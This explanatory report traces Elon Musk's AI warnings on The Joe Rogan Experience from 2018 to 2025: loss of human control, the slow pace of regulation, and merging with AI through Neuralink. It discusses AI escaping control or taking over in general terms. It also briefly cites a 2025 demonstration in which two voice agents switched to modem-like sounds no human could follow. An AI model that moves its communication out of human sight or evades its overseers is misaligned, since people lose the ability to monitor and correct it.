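# Elon Musk's AI warnings on The Joe Rogan Experience, 2018 to 2025

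## Musk's appearances on the podcast and how to read them

Elon Musk gave Joe Rogan seven long interviews between September 2018 and October 2025. He discussed artificial intelligence in all of them, but his account of its dangers changed. In the first interview, he expected AI to escape human control, whoever built it. "One thing is for sure, we will not control it," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He added that he had spent years urging people to slow AI down and regulate it, and had failed. In the October 2025 interview, he attributed the danger to the "woke mind virus", his pejorative name for a set of left-wing ideas, and to companies that train their AI on those ideas. He presented Grok, his own company's chatbot, as a truth-seeking alternative.

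Musk's place in the AI industry changed over the same years. He co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in February 2018, about half a year before his first appearance on the podcast. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes Grok and competes with OpenAI. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.

### The show and its audience

Rogan has worked as a stand-up comedian since 1988 and also commentates on mixed martial arts for the UFC, the sport's largest promoter. He started *The Joe Rogan Experience* (JRE) in December 2009 as a live video stream with a friend. Rogan and a guest talk about whatever comes up, often for about three hours and sometimes for more than five. The 2018 conversation with Musk ran to two and a half hours, according to *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. The conversation began with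 flamethrowers and a tunnel under Los Angeles before turning to AI.

Guests on the podcast have room to lay out arguments that a television interview would cut to a sentence, but much of what they say goes unchecked. When Rogan interviewed Donald Trump before the 2024 election, CNN counted 32 false claims by Trump and found no attempt by Rogan to correct any of them. Rogan told Musk in 2018 that Musk and the writer Sam Harris had badly frightened him about AI, so he already took the danger seriously when he questioned Musk in later episodes.

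JRE has a very large audience, but rankings disagree about whether it is still the largest. Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. Q2 2026* (2026) ranked it first by reach among American weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over, ahead of *Crime Junkie* and *The Daily*. On Apple's 2026 chart, JRE fell from first the year before to third, behind the same two shows, as Hartley (2026) reported in *Joe Rogan Ousted From Top Spot on Podcast Chart*. Spotify still ranked it first in the United States. The show's YouTube channel had about 21 million subscribers in November 2026. Rogan said in April 2019 that the podcast was getting 190 million downloads a month.

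Young men make up an unusually large share of these listeners. *Joe Rogan Effect*, by Ash, Galletta and colleagues, used data from software that records what people watch and hear, rather than relying on their memory. Rogan was the political creator young men consumed most across audio and video, and young men accounted for nearly 90% of the viewing and listening time. For many of them, Musk's conversations with Rogan may well be the longest discussion of AI risk they have heard.

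### The seven episodes

Rogan numbers his main episodes, and the numbers are the safest way to identify them.

| Episode | Date | Musk's position in AI at the time | Main AI theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1169 | 6 September 2018 | Off OpenAI's board since February; owner of Neuralink, a brain-implant company | Loss of human control, and his failed calls to slow and regulate AI |
| #1470 | 7 May 2020 | Neuralink and Tesla's self-driving software; no general AI company | Merging with AI through a brain implant |
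| #1609 | 11 February 2021 | Neuralink and Tesla's self-driving software; no general AI company | Neuralink as a fast link between brain and computer |
| #2054 | 31 October 2023 | Founder of xAI that year; owner of the social network X | The danger of "woke" AI |
| #2223 | 4 November 2024 | Head of xAI; in a legal fight with OpenAI | Grok, and the odds of a good or bad outcome |
| #2281 | 28 February 2025 | Head of xAI, which had just released Grok 3; adviser to President Trump | Grok in the studio, and dates for AI overtaking people |
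| #2404 | 31 October 2025 | Head of xAI, which had merged with X in March | Truth-seeking as the way to make AI safe |

Many pages, including The Singju Post's, date Musk's first episode to 7 September 2018. Bloomberg reported that he spoke on a live broadcast "late Thursday", which was 6 September. The difference is probably due to time zones, since late evening in California is already the next day further east.

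Some fan pages give a total other than seven. The early part of the count is easy to confirm, because Tesla North's *The Joe Rogan Experience #1609 with Elon Musk Hits YouTube* (2021) described the February 2021 episode as Musk's third visit on the day it was released. Anghami's *#2054*, a listing on a music and podcast service, records the October 2023 episode under Musk's name. Reposts are a likely source of the confusion. JRE Archived Research Series' *Elon Musk #1470* is a May 2020 conversation reposted with "2026" in the title. The same uploader's copy of #2223, *Elon Musk*, is billed as "the most anticipated interview of 2026", though the interview took place two years before that. Another repost of #2223 is titled *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024), and anyone searching by title could easily mistake it for a separate interview.

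It is less clear whether Musk returned in 2026. Hartley mentions "Rogan's interview with Elon Musk" as one of the year's most-listened-to episodes but gives no number or date. This could be #2404, which came out on October 31, 2025 and would have picked up many of its listeners over the following months, or a newer episode. Musk was still giving interviews about AI in October 2026, when he told his biographer Walter Isaacson on a different podcast that "AI and robots" would have to fix the US government's deficit (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). The count of seven is therefore firm up to October 2025 and provisional after that.

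The spacing of the episodes matters more than their number. Musk did not appear between February 2021 and October 2023, a gap of more than two and a half years. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Musk bought Twitter, renamed it X and founded xAI. His emphasis on "woke" AI appears after the gap, so the podcast alone can't show which of those events came before the change in his thinking and which came after. Explaining the change requires evidence from outside the show.

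### The basic terms

Four terms from the study of AI risk help in following the interviews, although Musk and Rogan often talk around them without using them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Definitions vary widely, so two people who predict AGI for the same year may be predicting different things. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the most capable people at nearly every mental task. Neither term implies that the machine has feelings. In 2018 Rogan combined these ideas in one question, asking how far off something "really truly sentient" was and also mentioning machines that make moral judgements, improve themselves and protect themselves from people. Musk didn't give a date and instead described companies and social networks as joint organisms of people and machines.

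An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive but never regain the ability to decide what happens to them, so a loss of control over AI can count as an existential risk even if the AI kills nobody.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend, which is a narrower question than whether the AI is good for the world. If a company succeeds in giving its model values that Musk objects to, the model is aligned with its makers, and his complaint is with their choice. Alignment has failed if the company gives the model a harmless-sounding goal and the model does something terrible in pursuit of it. Musk's later warnings contain both complaints, and he doesn't always separate them.

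### How far to trust the transcripts

The transcripts of these conversations come from third parties. Some use software and others may use human typists, but neither method is reliable when two people talk over each other. At least two full transcripts of the 2018 episode are available to compare. Sonix, an automated transcription company with no connection to the show, published *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, and The Singju Post published another.

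The Sonix and Singju Post transcripts sometimes contradict each other. In Sonix's version, Musk describes AI as "informed strangely by the human limbic system", the part of the brain he associates with primitive drives. In The Singju Post's version, AI "isn't formed" by it. Sonix must be right, because Musk goes on to describe AI as largely "our id writ large", which only makes sense if human drives shape it. But Sonix also makes many mistakes. It turns Eric Garcetti, then the mayor of Los Angeles, into "Eric Carr". Where Musk describes his campaign to slow AI, The Singju Post has "This was futile" and Sonix has the garbled "That's what's futile".

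Early in The Singju Post's version, the word "like" is missing from many sentences, as if someone had used search-and-replace to remove a verbal tic. Rogan's self-mocking "chimps like me" becomes "chimps me". The deletion also turns comparisons into literal statements, so being in a tunnel is no longer like being in a submarine but is being in one. That error is obvious, but in a passage about AI the same edit could turn an analogy into a prediction.

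Sometimes the two transcripts leave doubt about what Musk said. Just before the talk turned to AI, Rogan marvelled at how much Musk gets done, and Musk replied that he was not bad for a human. In Sonix's transcript he then says, "I will not be able to hold a candle to AI", which is a modest remark about himself. The Singju Post has "we" instead of "I", which makes it a prediction about all humans. Both fit the conversation, so the only way to tell which he said is to check the recording.

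Transcripts can also mislabel speakers, attributing one man's words to the other. In Sonix's version, a single speaker asks what will happen once the genie is out of the bottle. The Singju Post splits the question in two, mistranscribes "genie" as "change" and attributes the second half to Rogan. Even correctly labelled transcripts need careful reading, because much of the most dramatic language is Rogan's. Rogan suggested that humanity was in something like a "doomsday countdown". Musk answered that it was not necessarily that, and accepted only Rogan's milder phrase, "out of control".

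Print also loses tone of voice, so Musk's jokes look much the same as his serious statements. During the 2018 interview he drank whiskey and took a drag of a joint of tobacco and marijuana, which got far more press attention than anything he said about AI. He also joked throughout. He agreed that he was an alien, and when Rogan brought up people kicking robots, Musk warned that the robots' "memory is very good".

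Press reports attributed the episode's best-known line, "nobody listened", to Musk alone, speaking about his campaign to slow AI. In The Singju Post's version, Rogan says it first. Musk says only that he tried for years, Rogan replies that this is like a scene in a movie where the robots take over and adds "Nobody listened", and Musk repeats it.

Sonix's transcript is fuller. In it, Musk says, "I tried for years, and nobody listened." Rogan begins the comparison with a movie, Musk says "Nobody listened" again over him, and Rogan finishes his thought and then asks, "Nobody listened?" Musk confirms it. This sequence is much more believable. Rogan's words make sense as a startled question about something he has just heard, but much less as his own conclusion, since Musk had not yet told him how people had responded. Transcribers also easily lose words when speakers overlap, while inventing a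 clause that happens to match the press reports would be a stranger error. Musk almost certainly said the line, and Rogan repeated it.

The mistake has already spread. *Joe Rogan #1169*, a page on the fan site Musk Wiki, warns that the public transcripts differ, so it quotes only short lines that appear word for word on The Singju Post. Its quotation about the failed campaign therefore stops at "I tried for years."

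## The failed campaign to slow AI, as told in September 2018

Rogan opened the subject in episode #1169 by asking Musk whether he was "honestly, legitimately concerned" about AI. Musk said he was, though less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude", according to The Singju Post's transcript. When Rogan asked whether he had given up some of his hope and stopped worrying as much, Musk said, "Pretty much." He had stopped expecting to change what happened, but he did not think AI had become any safer.

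### What he expected AI to do

Musk told Rogan that AI was "not necessarily bad" but was "definitely going to be outside of human control". He later said the outcome could be terrible or great. Loss of control and harm are harder to separate than he suggested, because a permanent loss of control can itself count as an existential catastrophe.

In the near term, Musk was more afraid of people than of AI itself. He said it would be "very tempting to use AI as a weapon", and that people would do it. On the way to "serious AI", he thought the most likely danger was "humans using it against each other". This forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence, and it was partly a description of the present. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, noted that the United States had put autonomy into certain weapon systems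 for decades.

Rogan then wondered whether people's hunger for the newest phone or laptop was a kind of instinct, like ants building an anthill, that drove them towards something they couldn't stop. Musk said it felt as if "we are the biological bootloader for AI". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer by loading its operating system and is then no longer needed. Musk said the non-human share of intelligence was growing and that people would eventually make up "a very small percentage" of it.

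Humans could hold a shrinking share of the world's intelligence and still keep control, just as they control the engines that do most of the world's heavy lifting. Musk's conclusion also requires that AI improve itself and outpace the people who built it. Rogan made most of that argument, saying that AI would be able to improve itself and do thousands of years of innovation very quickly. Musk answered "Yes" and "Yeah".

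Musk himself introduced the word "singularity", comparing the arrival of such an AI to a black hole, where nobody outside can see what happens past the event horizon. But if nothing past the horizon is predictable, it is hard to see how he could be certain about who would be in control. He could reasonably have replied that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

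Musk thought the best outcome for people was probably to merge with AI, through the kind of brain link Neuralink was working on. Rogan, less hopeful, asked why a machine would keep such a destructive species alive, then offered some reasons himself, such as good music and great movies. Musk agreed, and years later he based his own safety argument on a similar idea, that an AI would find humanity interesting. But when Rogan suggested that people might look to an AI the way warring chimpanzees look to people, Musk asked how much anyone thinks about chimps and answered, "Not much." On this view, an AI might be dangerous to people without hating them, because it did not care about them.

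### Seat belts and the speed of regulation

When Rogan asked what had made him a fatalist, Musk pointed to his failed campaign and explained why he expected rules to come too late. Normally, he said, a new technology first causes damage or death. An outcry and an investigation follow, and years go by. Then a committee looks into it, officials write rules, and oversight begins. He thought the car industry, for example, had fought off seat-belt rules for more than a decade, even though the numbers plainly showed that belts saved lives. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous."

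Musk had made a fuller version of the argument at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, by e-Discovery Team, transcribes his remarks. He said society could put up with slow regulation in the past because car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some people but never endangered society as a whole, so there was time to learn from them. He also said that if a company holds back while its rivals build AI, "they will crush you", and its shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. He argued that regulators therefore have to make all companies pause until it is safe to continue.

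Musk was roughly right about the dates for seat belts. Some American carmakers were selling lap belts as an option by the mid-1950s, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. Congress gave the federal government power over vehicle safety in 1966, and new cars had to have belts from January 1968. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear them. But Musk was too quick to blame the carmakers for all the delay. Many drivers disliked belts and left them unfastened long after every new car had them, and the industry's fiercest fight, in the 1970s and early 1980s, was over airbags and other automatic restraints.

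The seat belt example also weakens the case for the committee Musk went on to propose. By his own account, everyone who looked at the numbers knew that belts worked, and regulation was slow anyway. The obstacle was resistance, which more knowledge would not have removed. With AI in 2018, regulators had no proven safety device to require, and experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. A committee could help with those open questions, but it could do much less about an industry that didn't want rules.

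Musk was too pessimistic about whether governments could act on a warning, since lawmakers in the EU and California have passed AI laws without waiting for an AI disaster with mass casualties. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable models, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include a model evading its developer's control.

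Both laws are still much weaker than what Musk asked the governors for. Neither requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model, and the United States has no federal equivalent. SB 53 mainly gives the state information, which in Musk's scheme is closer to insight than to oversight. It came more than seven years after he spoke to Rogan. Whether that is too late depends on when AI becomes dangerous, and he gave Rogan no date for that.

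### A committee to gain insight

Musk's proposal on the podcast was modest given how alarmed he was. He said the government should set up a committee to find out what was happening in AI, which he called "an obvious thing to do". Once the committee understood the field, it could propose rules. Rogan didn't like the idea of the government handling AI and said he would rather Musk did it. Musk replied that he had no power to regulate other companies. Rogan suggested that companies could agree among themselves, as they do about not dumping toxic waste in the ocean. But companies refrain from dumping waste mostly because laws forbid it, so the example tends to support Musk's case for regulation.

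Musk wanted a regulatory agency that would begin by learning about the field. "Right now the government doesn't even have insight," he said. Learning first is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma in technology policy. While a technology is young, regulators don't know enough to write good rules, and by the time they do, the technology may be too well established to change. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, raised the first half of this dilemma at the 2017 meeting. Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Ducey was surprised by the suggestion to "bring regulations before we know what we are dealing with".

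That was an exaggeration. The White House had set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in May 2016, more than a year before. Its members came from twenty federal departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency. According to the National Science and Technology Council, its job included monitoring AI in industry and watching for important milestones. The White House also held five public workshops in 2016, one of them on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for information. In August 2018, less than a month before Musk's interview with Rogan, Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

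None of these bodies had the job Musk had in mind. The subcommittee coordinated agencies and gave advice, but it was not a regulator that could make companies pause. Congress wanted its commission to help the country advance in AI, not slow it down. KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) quoted Musk telling the governors that once there was awareness, "people will be extremely afraid". But the government had already begun to look into AI, and in a 2016 report the White House judged it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

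*White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reproduces the White House report's reasoning that fears about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and invest in research on later ones. This argument depends on there being plenty of time. If AI could become dangerous within a decade or so, a government that believed the warning would want to take steps that a doubtful one would not, such as building the power to halt a project. Musk and the White House disagreed more about how long a committee could take than about what it should do.

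### Obama, Congress and the governors

Musk told Rogan that he had warned everyone he could. He said he had met Obama "just for one reason", to talk about AI, and that Obama "certainly listened". He had also met with Congress and spoken at "a meeting of all 50 governors". He said no one seemed to realise where AI was going.

Musk testified about the Obama meeting in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had met Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone other than Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Lopatto and Robertson (2026) wrote in their live coverage of the trial that Savitt also asked about press reports or White House statements and sounded doubtful. The jury later sided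 with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but it was not asked to decide what Musk had told Obama.

Musk's account has some independent support. In a 2016 *Wired* interview, which MIRI quotes, Obama said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about superintelligent machines. Musk had also been telling the story since at least 2018, well before the lawsuit gave him a reason to. The details are less certain. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) dates a one-on-one meeting to May 2015. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Musk saying he used his only one-on-one with Obama to encourage AI regulation, and mentions a dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. These may have been separate occasions. Obama very probably heard the warning from Musk himself, but only Musk has said that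 it was the purpose of the meeting.

Obama's response was mild. In the *Wired* interview, he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", but he put that perhaps three or five decades away and expected the next generations to work it out. He wanted the government to have "a relatively light touch" and invest heavily in research, according to Futurism's *Obama*. Musk told Isaacson that "Obama got it" but that he was never going to make it a priority, which fits Obama's public remarks. The Obama Foundation reports that Obama has since said AI will be more disruptive than social media and needs public oversight.

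Musk gave Rogan no names or dates for his meetings with Congress, so that part of the story is hard to check. The governors' meeting is much better documented, and he exaggerated its attendance. The National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* puts it at "more than 30 governors". The Associated Press reported that before Musk asked for AI regulation, he asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. That doesn't make the warning insincere, and he admitted to the governors that regulation could be "pretty irksome". When Ducey objected, Musk predicted that AI companies would "squawk" about innovation and said he doubted they would leave the country over regulation. California later passed a law on frontier AI while Congress did not, so governors were perhaps a more suitable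 audience for a national problem than they seemed.

### Warnings in public, a laboratory in private

Musk's campaign began inside the AI industry. In 2012, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, persuaded him that AI was a threat to humanity, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor its work. Musk then argued about the danger with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who saw smarter machines as the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist" for favouring humans. Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind but failed. Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk, but Isaacson writes that it met only once and that Musk thought it was worthless.

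In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That autumn he compared AI developers to people who summon a demon they think they can control. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) described a dinner that November at which Mark Zuckerberg and his Facebook researchers tried without success to talk Musk out of his fears. The two men were still arguing in July 2017, when Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

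Musk's requests changed over these years. In his 2014 tweet, he asked people only to be "super careful". In January 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on existential risks. The letter called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to slow down. A second letter that summer warned of an arms race in AI weapons. By July 2017 he wanted a regulator that could make every company pause. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, six months before the podcast, he said AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and again asked for a public body that would first gain insight into AI and then oversee it.

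He also put money into the problem. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and that July the institute announced grants to 37 research teams, funded mostly by his donation. He testified that he gave OpenAI about $38 million.

Musk described to Rogan a campaign to slow AI down, but in the middle of it he helped start OpenAI, a laboratory whose goal, as Metz put it, was to create superintelligence with safeguards. The founders reasoned that many competing systems would be safer than a few controlled by large corporations. That argument for spreading AI is hard to combine with an argument for slowing it. In a 2016 email that lawyers showed at the trial, Musk worried that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" with DeepMind and that its non-profit form had weakened its sense of urgency. A few weeks after the Facebook dinner, he had also phoned Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's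 AI lab, to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

Musk would presumably answer that Google was going ahead anyway, so a safer competitor was better than none. That position is coherent, but it also makes him one of the competitors under the pressure he described to the governors.

### What researchers replied, and whether nobody listened

*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected five replies to Musk's speech to the governors, two of which said he was worrying too early. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales called the remarks "alarmist". Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, accepted that the concern was legitimate but thought the danger was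 30 to 50 years or more away, and warned that restrictions would make the United States lose its race with China. AI has since advanced much faster than these estimates allowed for, so in hindsight the objection about timing is the weakest of the replies. Ford's point about China does not depend on when the danger arrives, and it is a real problem for any plan in which a single government tells its own companies to pause.

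Other critics said Musk had picked the wrong danger. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called his "obsession" a distraction from jobs and weapons, and saw no need for a new regulator. Walsh agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating immediately, but wanted them to start with "the stupid AI we have today": biased algorithms, killer robots, invasions of privacy and the distortion of political debate. Walsh's argument was probably the best reply Musk got. It didn't depend on when superintelligence would arrive, and on weapons it matched what Musk would tell Rogan a year later.

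Critics quoted by KPBS suspected that Musk cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand". The money he gave away is evidence against the simplest form of that charge, since there are cheaper ways to get attention.

By September 2018 his concern was well within the mainstream of the field, though many researchers still rejected it. That March, Etzioni called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Hassabis and other leaders of the field, however, had signed the January 2015 letter. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, eight members of a nine-person panel said superintelligence was possible, and Musk, the ninth, said no as a joke. The Future of Life Institute organised the conference, so the panel was not a random sample. DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety research groups by 2018, and Metz judged that scientists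 and technology leaders were moving towards Musk's view even as they mocked him.

Politicians had also noticed Musk's warnings. When Musk brought up Obama on the podcast, Rogan joked about Hillary Clinton, apparently unaware that she had already written about the subject. In *What Happened* (2017), her memoir of the 2016 election, Clinton quoted Musk's description of AI as "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", which he gave at the governors' meeting (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). She wrote that she came home from each campaign trip to Silicon Valley "more alarmed", and that her staff dreaded her bringing up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. *Former U.S. CTO* (Shen, 2017) reported that Megan Smith, who had co-signed the White House report's cover letter as Obama's chief technology officer, said in November 2017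 that Musk might be right.

Musk was wrong to say that "nobody listened", and he contradicted the claim when he said that Obama had. His complaint is fair if it is about results. Four years of warnings had brought him signatures, research and sympathetic remarks, but no regulator with the power to make companies pause, and no leading laboratory had slowed down, including the one he had helped found.

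### How the press covered it

The podcast might have given the regulatory argument its largest audience yet, but most of the coverage was about the joint. The Bloomberg report in Fortune had AI in its headline but mentioned it only once in the text, in a list of topics that included flamethrowers and the end of the universe. Much of the rest concerned Tesla. In August, Musk had tweeted that he had the funding to take the company private, then dropped the plan 17 days later. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sent him a subpoena, and investors were suing. For a financial reporter, a chief executive smoking marijuana on a live broadcast in the middle of this was an obvious story.

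The South African site TimesLIVE tried to make up for this with *Don't blame the dagga*, which complained that Musk's comments "got lost in the smoke" and listed five "scary" predictions from the interview, including AI as a weapon, the shrinking human share of intelligence and the loss of control. The article said he was no longer fearful, but he had said only that he worried less. It mentioned that he had tried to get AI regulated but left out his points about seat belts and a committee.

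## Merging with machines as the answer, 2018 to 2021

By September 2018, Musk was fatalistic about regulation, but he thought that if people couldn't control AI, they could merge with it. Neuralink, which he had co-founded two years earlier, would build the connection. He sketched this plan for Rogan in episode #1169 and explained it at much greater length in episode #1470, in May 2020. The later account includes numbers and dates, so it is easier to check than most of what he has said about AI.

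### A third layer of the mind

Musk described the mind as two layers. The limbic system, which he called the primitive brain, supplies drives such as fear, and the cortex plans and reasons. Neuroscientists consider this division too crude. Musk used it only as an analogy, and admitted in 2020 that a "brain purist" would argue with it. He said that people like having both layers and that he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either. AI could become a third, he said, "a tertiary cognition layer" in The Singju Post's transcript, which would work with the cortex as the cortex works with the limbic system.

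Musk thought phones already gave people a weak version of this layer. Because a phone stores videos perfectly and can answer almost any question, he considered its owner a cyborg already. But he saw the connection between a person's biological and digital selves as a "tiny straw" of information, which Neuralink was meant to turn into "a giant river". With enough bandwidth, he argued, the AI would not "de facto separate" from the person. If billions of people then chose to merge, he thought humanity's future would be "the sum of human will".

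By 2020 Musk was also worried about AI that did no harm. "Even in a benign scenario, we're kind of left behind," he said, according to Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020*. He said that to a fast computer, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a small example of this from a 2025 demonstration, in which two voice agents confirmed that they were both AI, then switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human could follow.

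Rogan worried that the first people to get implants would have a massive advantage. Musk guessed that an implant might make someone ten times as productive, so a buyer could take out a loan and quickly earn the money back. When Rogan said early buyers might get too far ahead for anyone to catch them, Musk answered that companies were already far more capable than any individual, since no one person could build a rocket but SpaceX's 8,000 people could. He was less concerned about gaps between people than about AI becoming "vastly beyond us and decoupled from human will". Rogan then suggested that merging was almost a requirement for survival. Musk disagreed, saying merging was only for people who wanted to be "along for the ride". This was a milder position than in 2018, when he had said Neuralink's purpose was existential.

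Musk therefore wanted merging both to help people keep up with AI and to keep AI tied to what people want. He told Rogan that this project, Neuralink, took up perhaps 5% of his "brain cycles", while SpaceX and Tesla took up by far the most.

### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Musk estimated that a person typing with their thumbs sends a phone 100 bits per second, and said that was "being generous". (One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) For a computer, he said, gigabits are trivial. A gigabit is a billion bits, so a link that carried one gigabit per second would be faster than thumbs by a factor of

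1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000.

Musk himself said "a million times faster", which understates the gap tenfold on his own figures.

Musk's figure of 100 bits per second was indeed generous. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates a rate of 10 bits per second for an expert typist using a full keyboard. Such a typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. Musk may have been counting eight bits per character, as computers often store them, which would give 80 bits per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people using an ordinary mouse averaged even less than the typist, at roughly 5 to 6 bits per second.

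The gigabit link would be a hundred million times faster than a person communicating at 10 bits per second. That gap would strengthen Musk's case only if people were slowed down by their fingers, and Zheng and Meister argue that the limit is in the brain. Speaking doesn't use the fingers, yet by their method a lecture in English at a comfortable pace runs at about 13 bits per second, barely faster than typing.

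Their best evidence comes from people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. A competitor studies the cube first, then solves it from memory, so the time spent taking in information is separate from the time spent moving. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so learning which one it is in takes 65 bits. One record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas studying would take far less time if slow hands were the main problem. Memory champions take in information at similar rates, and one memorised a shuffled deck of cards at about 18 bits per second.

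The brain also already has a very fast input connection. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, and that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second to the brain. Yet a person watching a screen extracts only about 10 bits per second from it, and the fast connection doesn't make people think any faster. Scientific American applied the finding to Musk's "bandwidth problem" and concluded that he would probably be disappointed if he solved it.

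Researchers dispute the figure. Xie and Alanwar put speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages and reading at 28 to 45, and they consider such estimates accurate only to about a factor of ten. Much of the difference comes from how each method treats predictable language, since a listener who can guess the next word learns less from hearing it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts a bottleneck below 50 bits per second across many tasks. Angle runs Paradromics, a rival implant company with a commercial interest in faster links, which makes the concession more persuasive. Whether the rate is 10 or 50 hardly matters to Musk's argument, because a gigabit per second is at least 20 million times either rate.

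Musk could reply that all these measurements capture only what people express, and that their thoughts may be much richer. He told Rogan that the brain puts a lot of effort into compressing a complex idea into words, which the listener then decompresses into "a very incomplete understanding". There is good evidence for part of this. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and reason about other people's minds, so thinking is more than silent speech. They also cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone shared theirs.

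But those differences between people make it harder to do without words. A word works because speaker and listener have both learned what it refers to, even if only roughly. A raw pattern of brain activity has no such shared meaning, so another person's brain couldn't simply read it. Something would have to translate it first, and the translation would bring back some of the loss Musk wanted to avoid.

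Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that a faster hidden stream of thought is possible and that only experiments can show how large it is. Jiang's main objection is that reading more of the brain is different from letting a person express more. An implant might pick up a word that someone is about to say, but also words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. The person still has to choose which of these to send. More electrodes produce more candidates to approve, and the limit becomes how fast the person can approve them. Software that predicts what the person means could spare them many of those choices, so Jiang expects real gains early on, especially for people whose paralysis keeps them from communicating in the usual ways, but expects the gains to shrink as the link gets faster.

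Musk also suggested that people could learn a foreign language by downloading a program, as in *The Matrix*. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts into the brain but doubts that it could install a physical skill. A pianist's brain has learned to work with a particular pair of hands, so copying its activity into someone else would not make them a pianist. Speaking a new language with a good accent is also partly a physical skill.

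Bandwidth severely limits people who cannot move or speak, but it probably limits healthy people only modestly. Nothing yet suggests that removing this limit would make anyone's conscious choices millions of times faster.

### Whether a faster link would give people control

An unlimited link would let a person and an AI exchange more information, but it would not guarantee that the person stayed in charge. Someone who can make ten yes-or-no choices a second, connected to a system that makes billions, could easily end up approving whatever the system proposed.

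The best reply comes from Musk's account of the brain. In 2018 he told Rogan that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and spends most of its computing power trying to make it happy, even though people think their reasoning is in charge. So the cleverer part of a mind can serve the simpler part, and people might direct a superintelligent third layer in the same way. This is a serious argument, because it shows that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. Implants might also help. Jiang notes that they could detect emotions and signs that a person has noticed an error, so an AI could learn what its user wanted without waiting for instructions.

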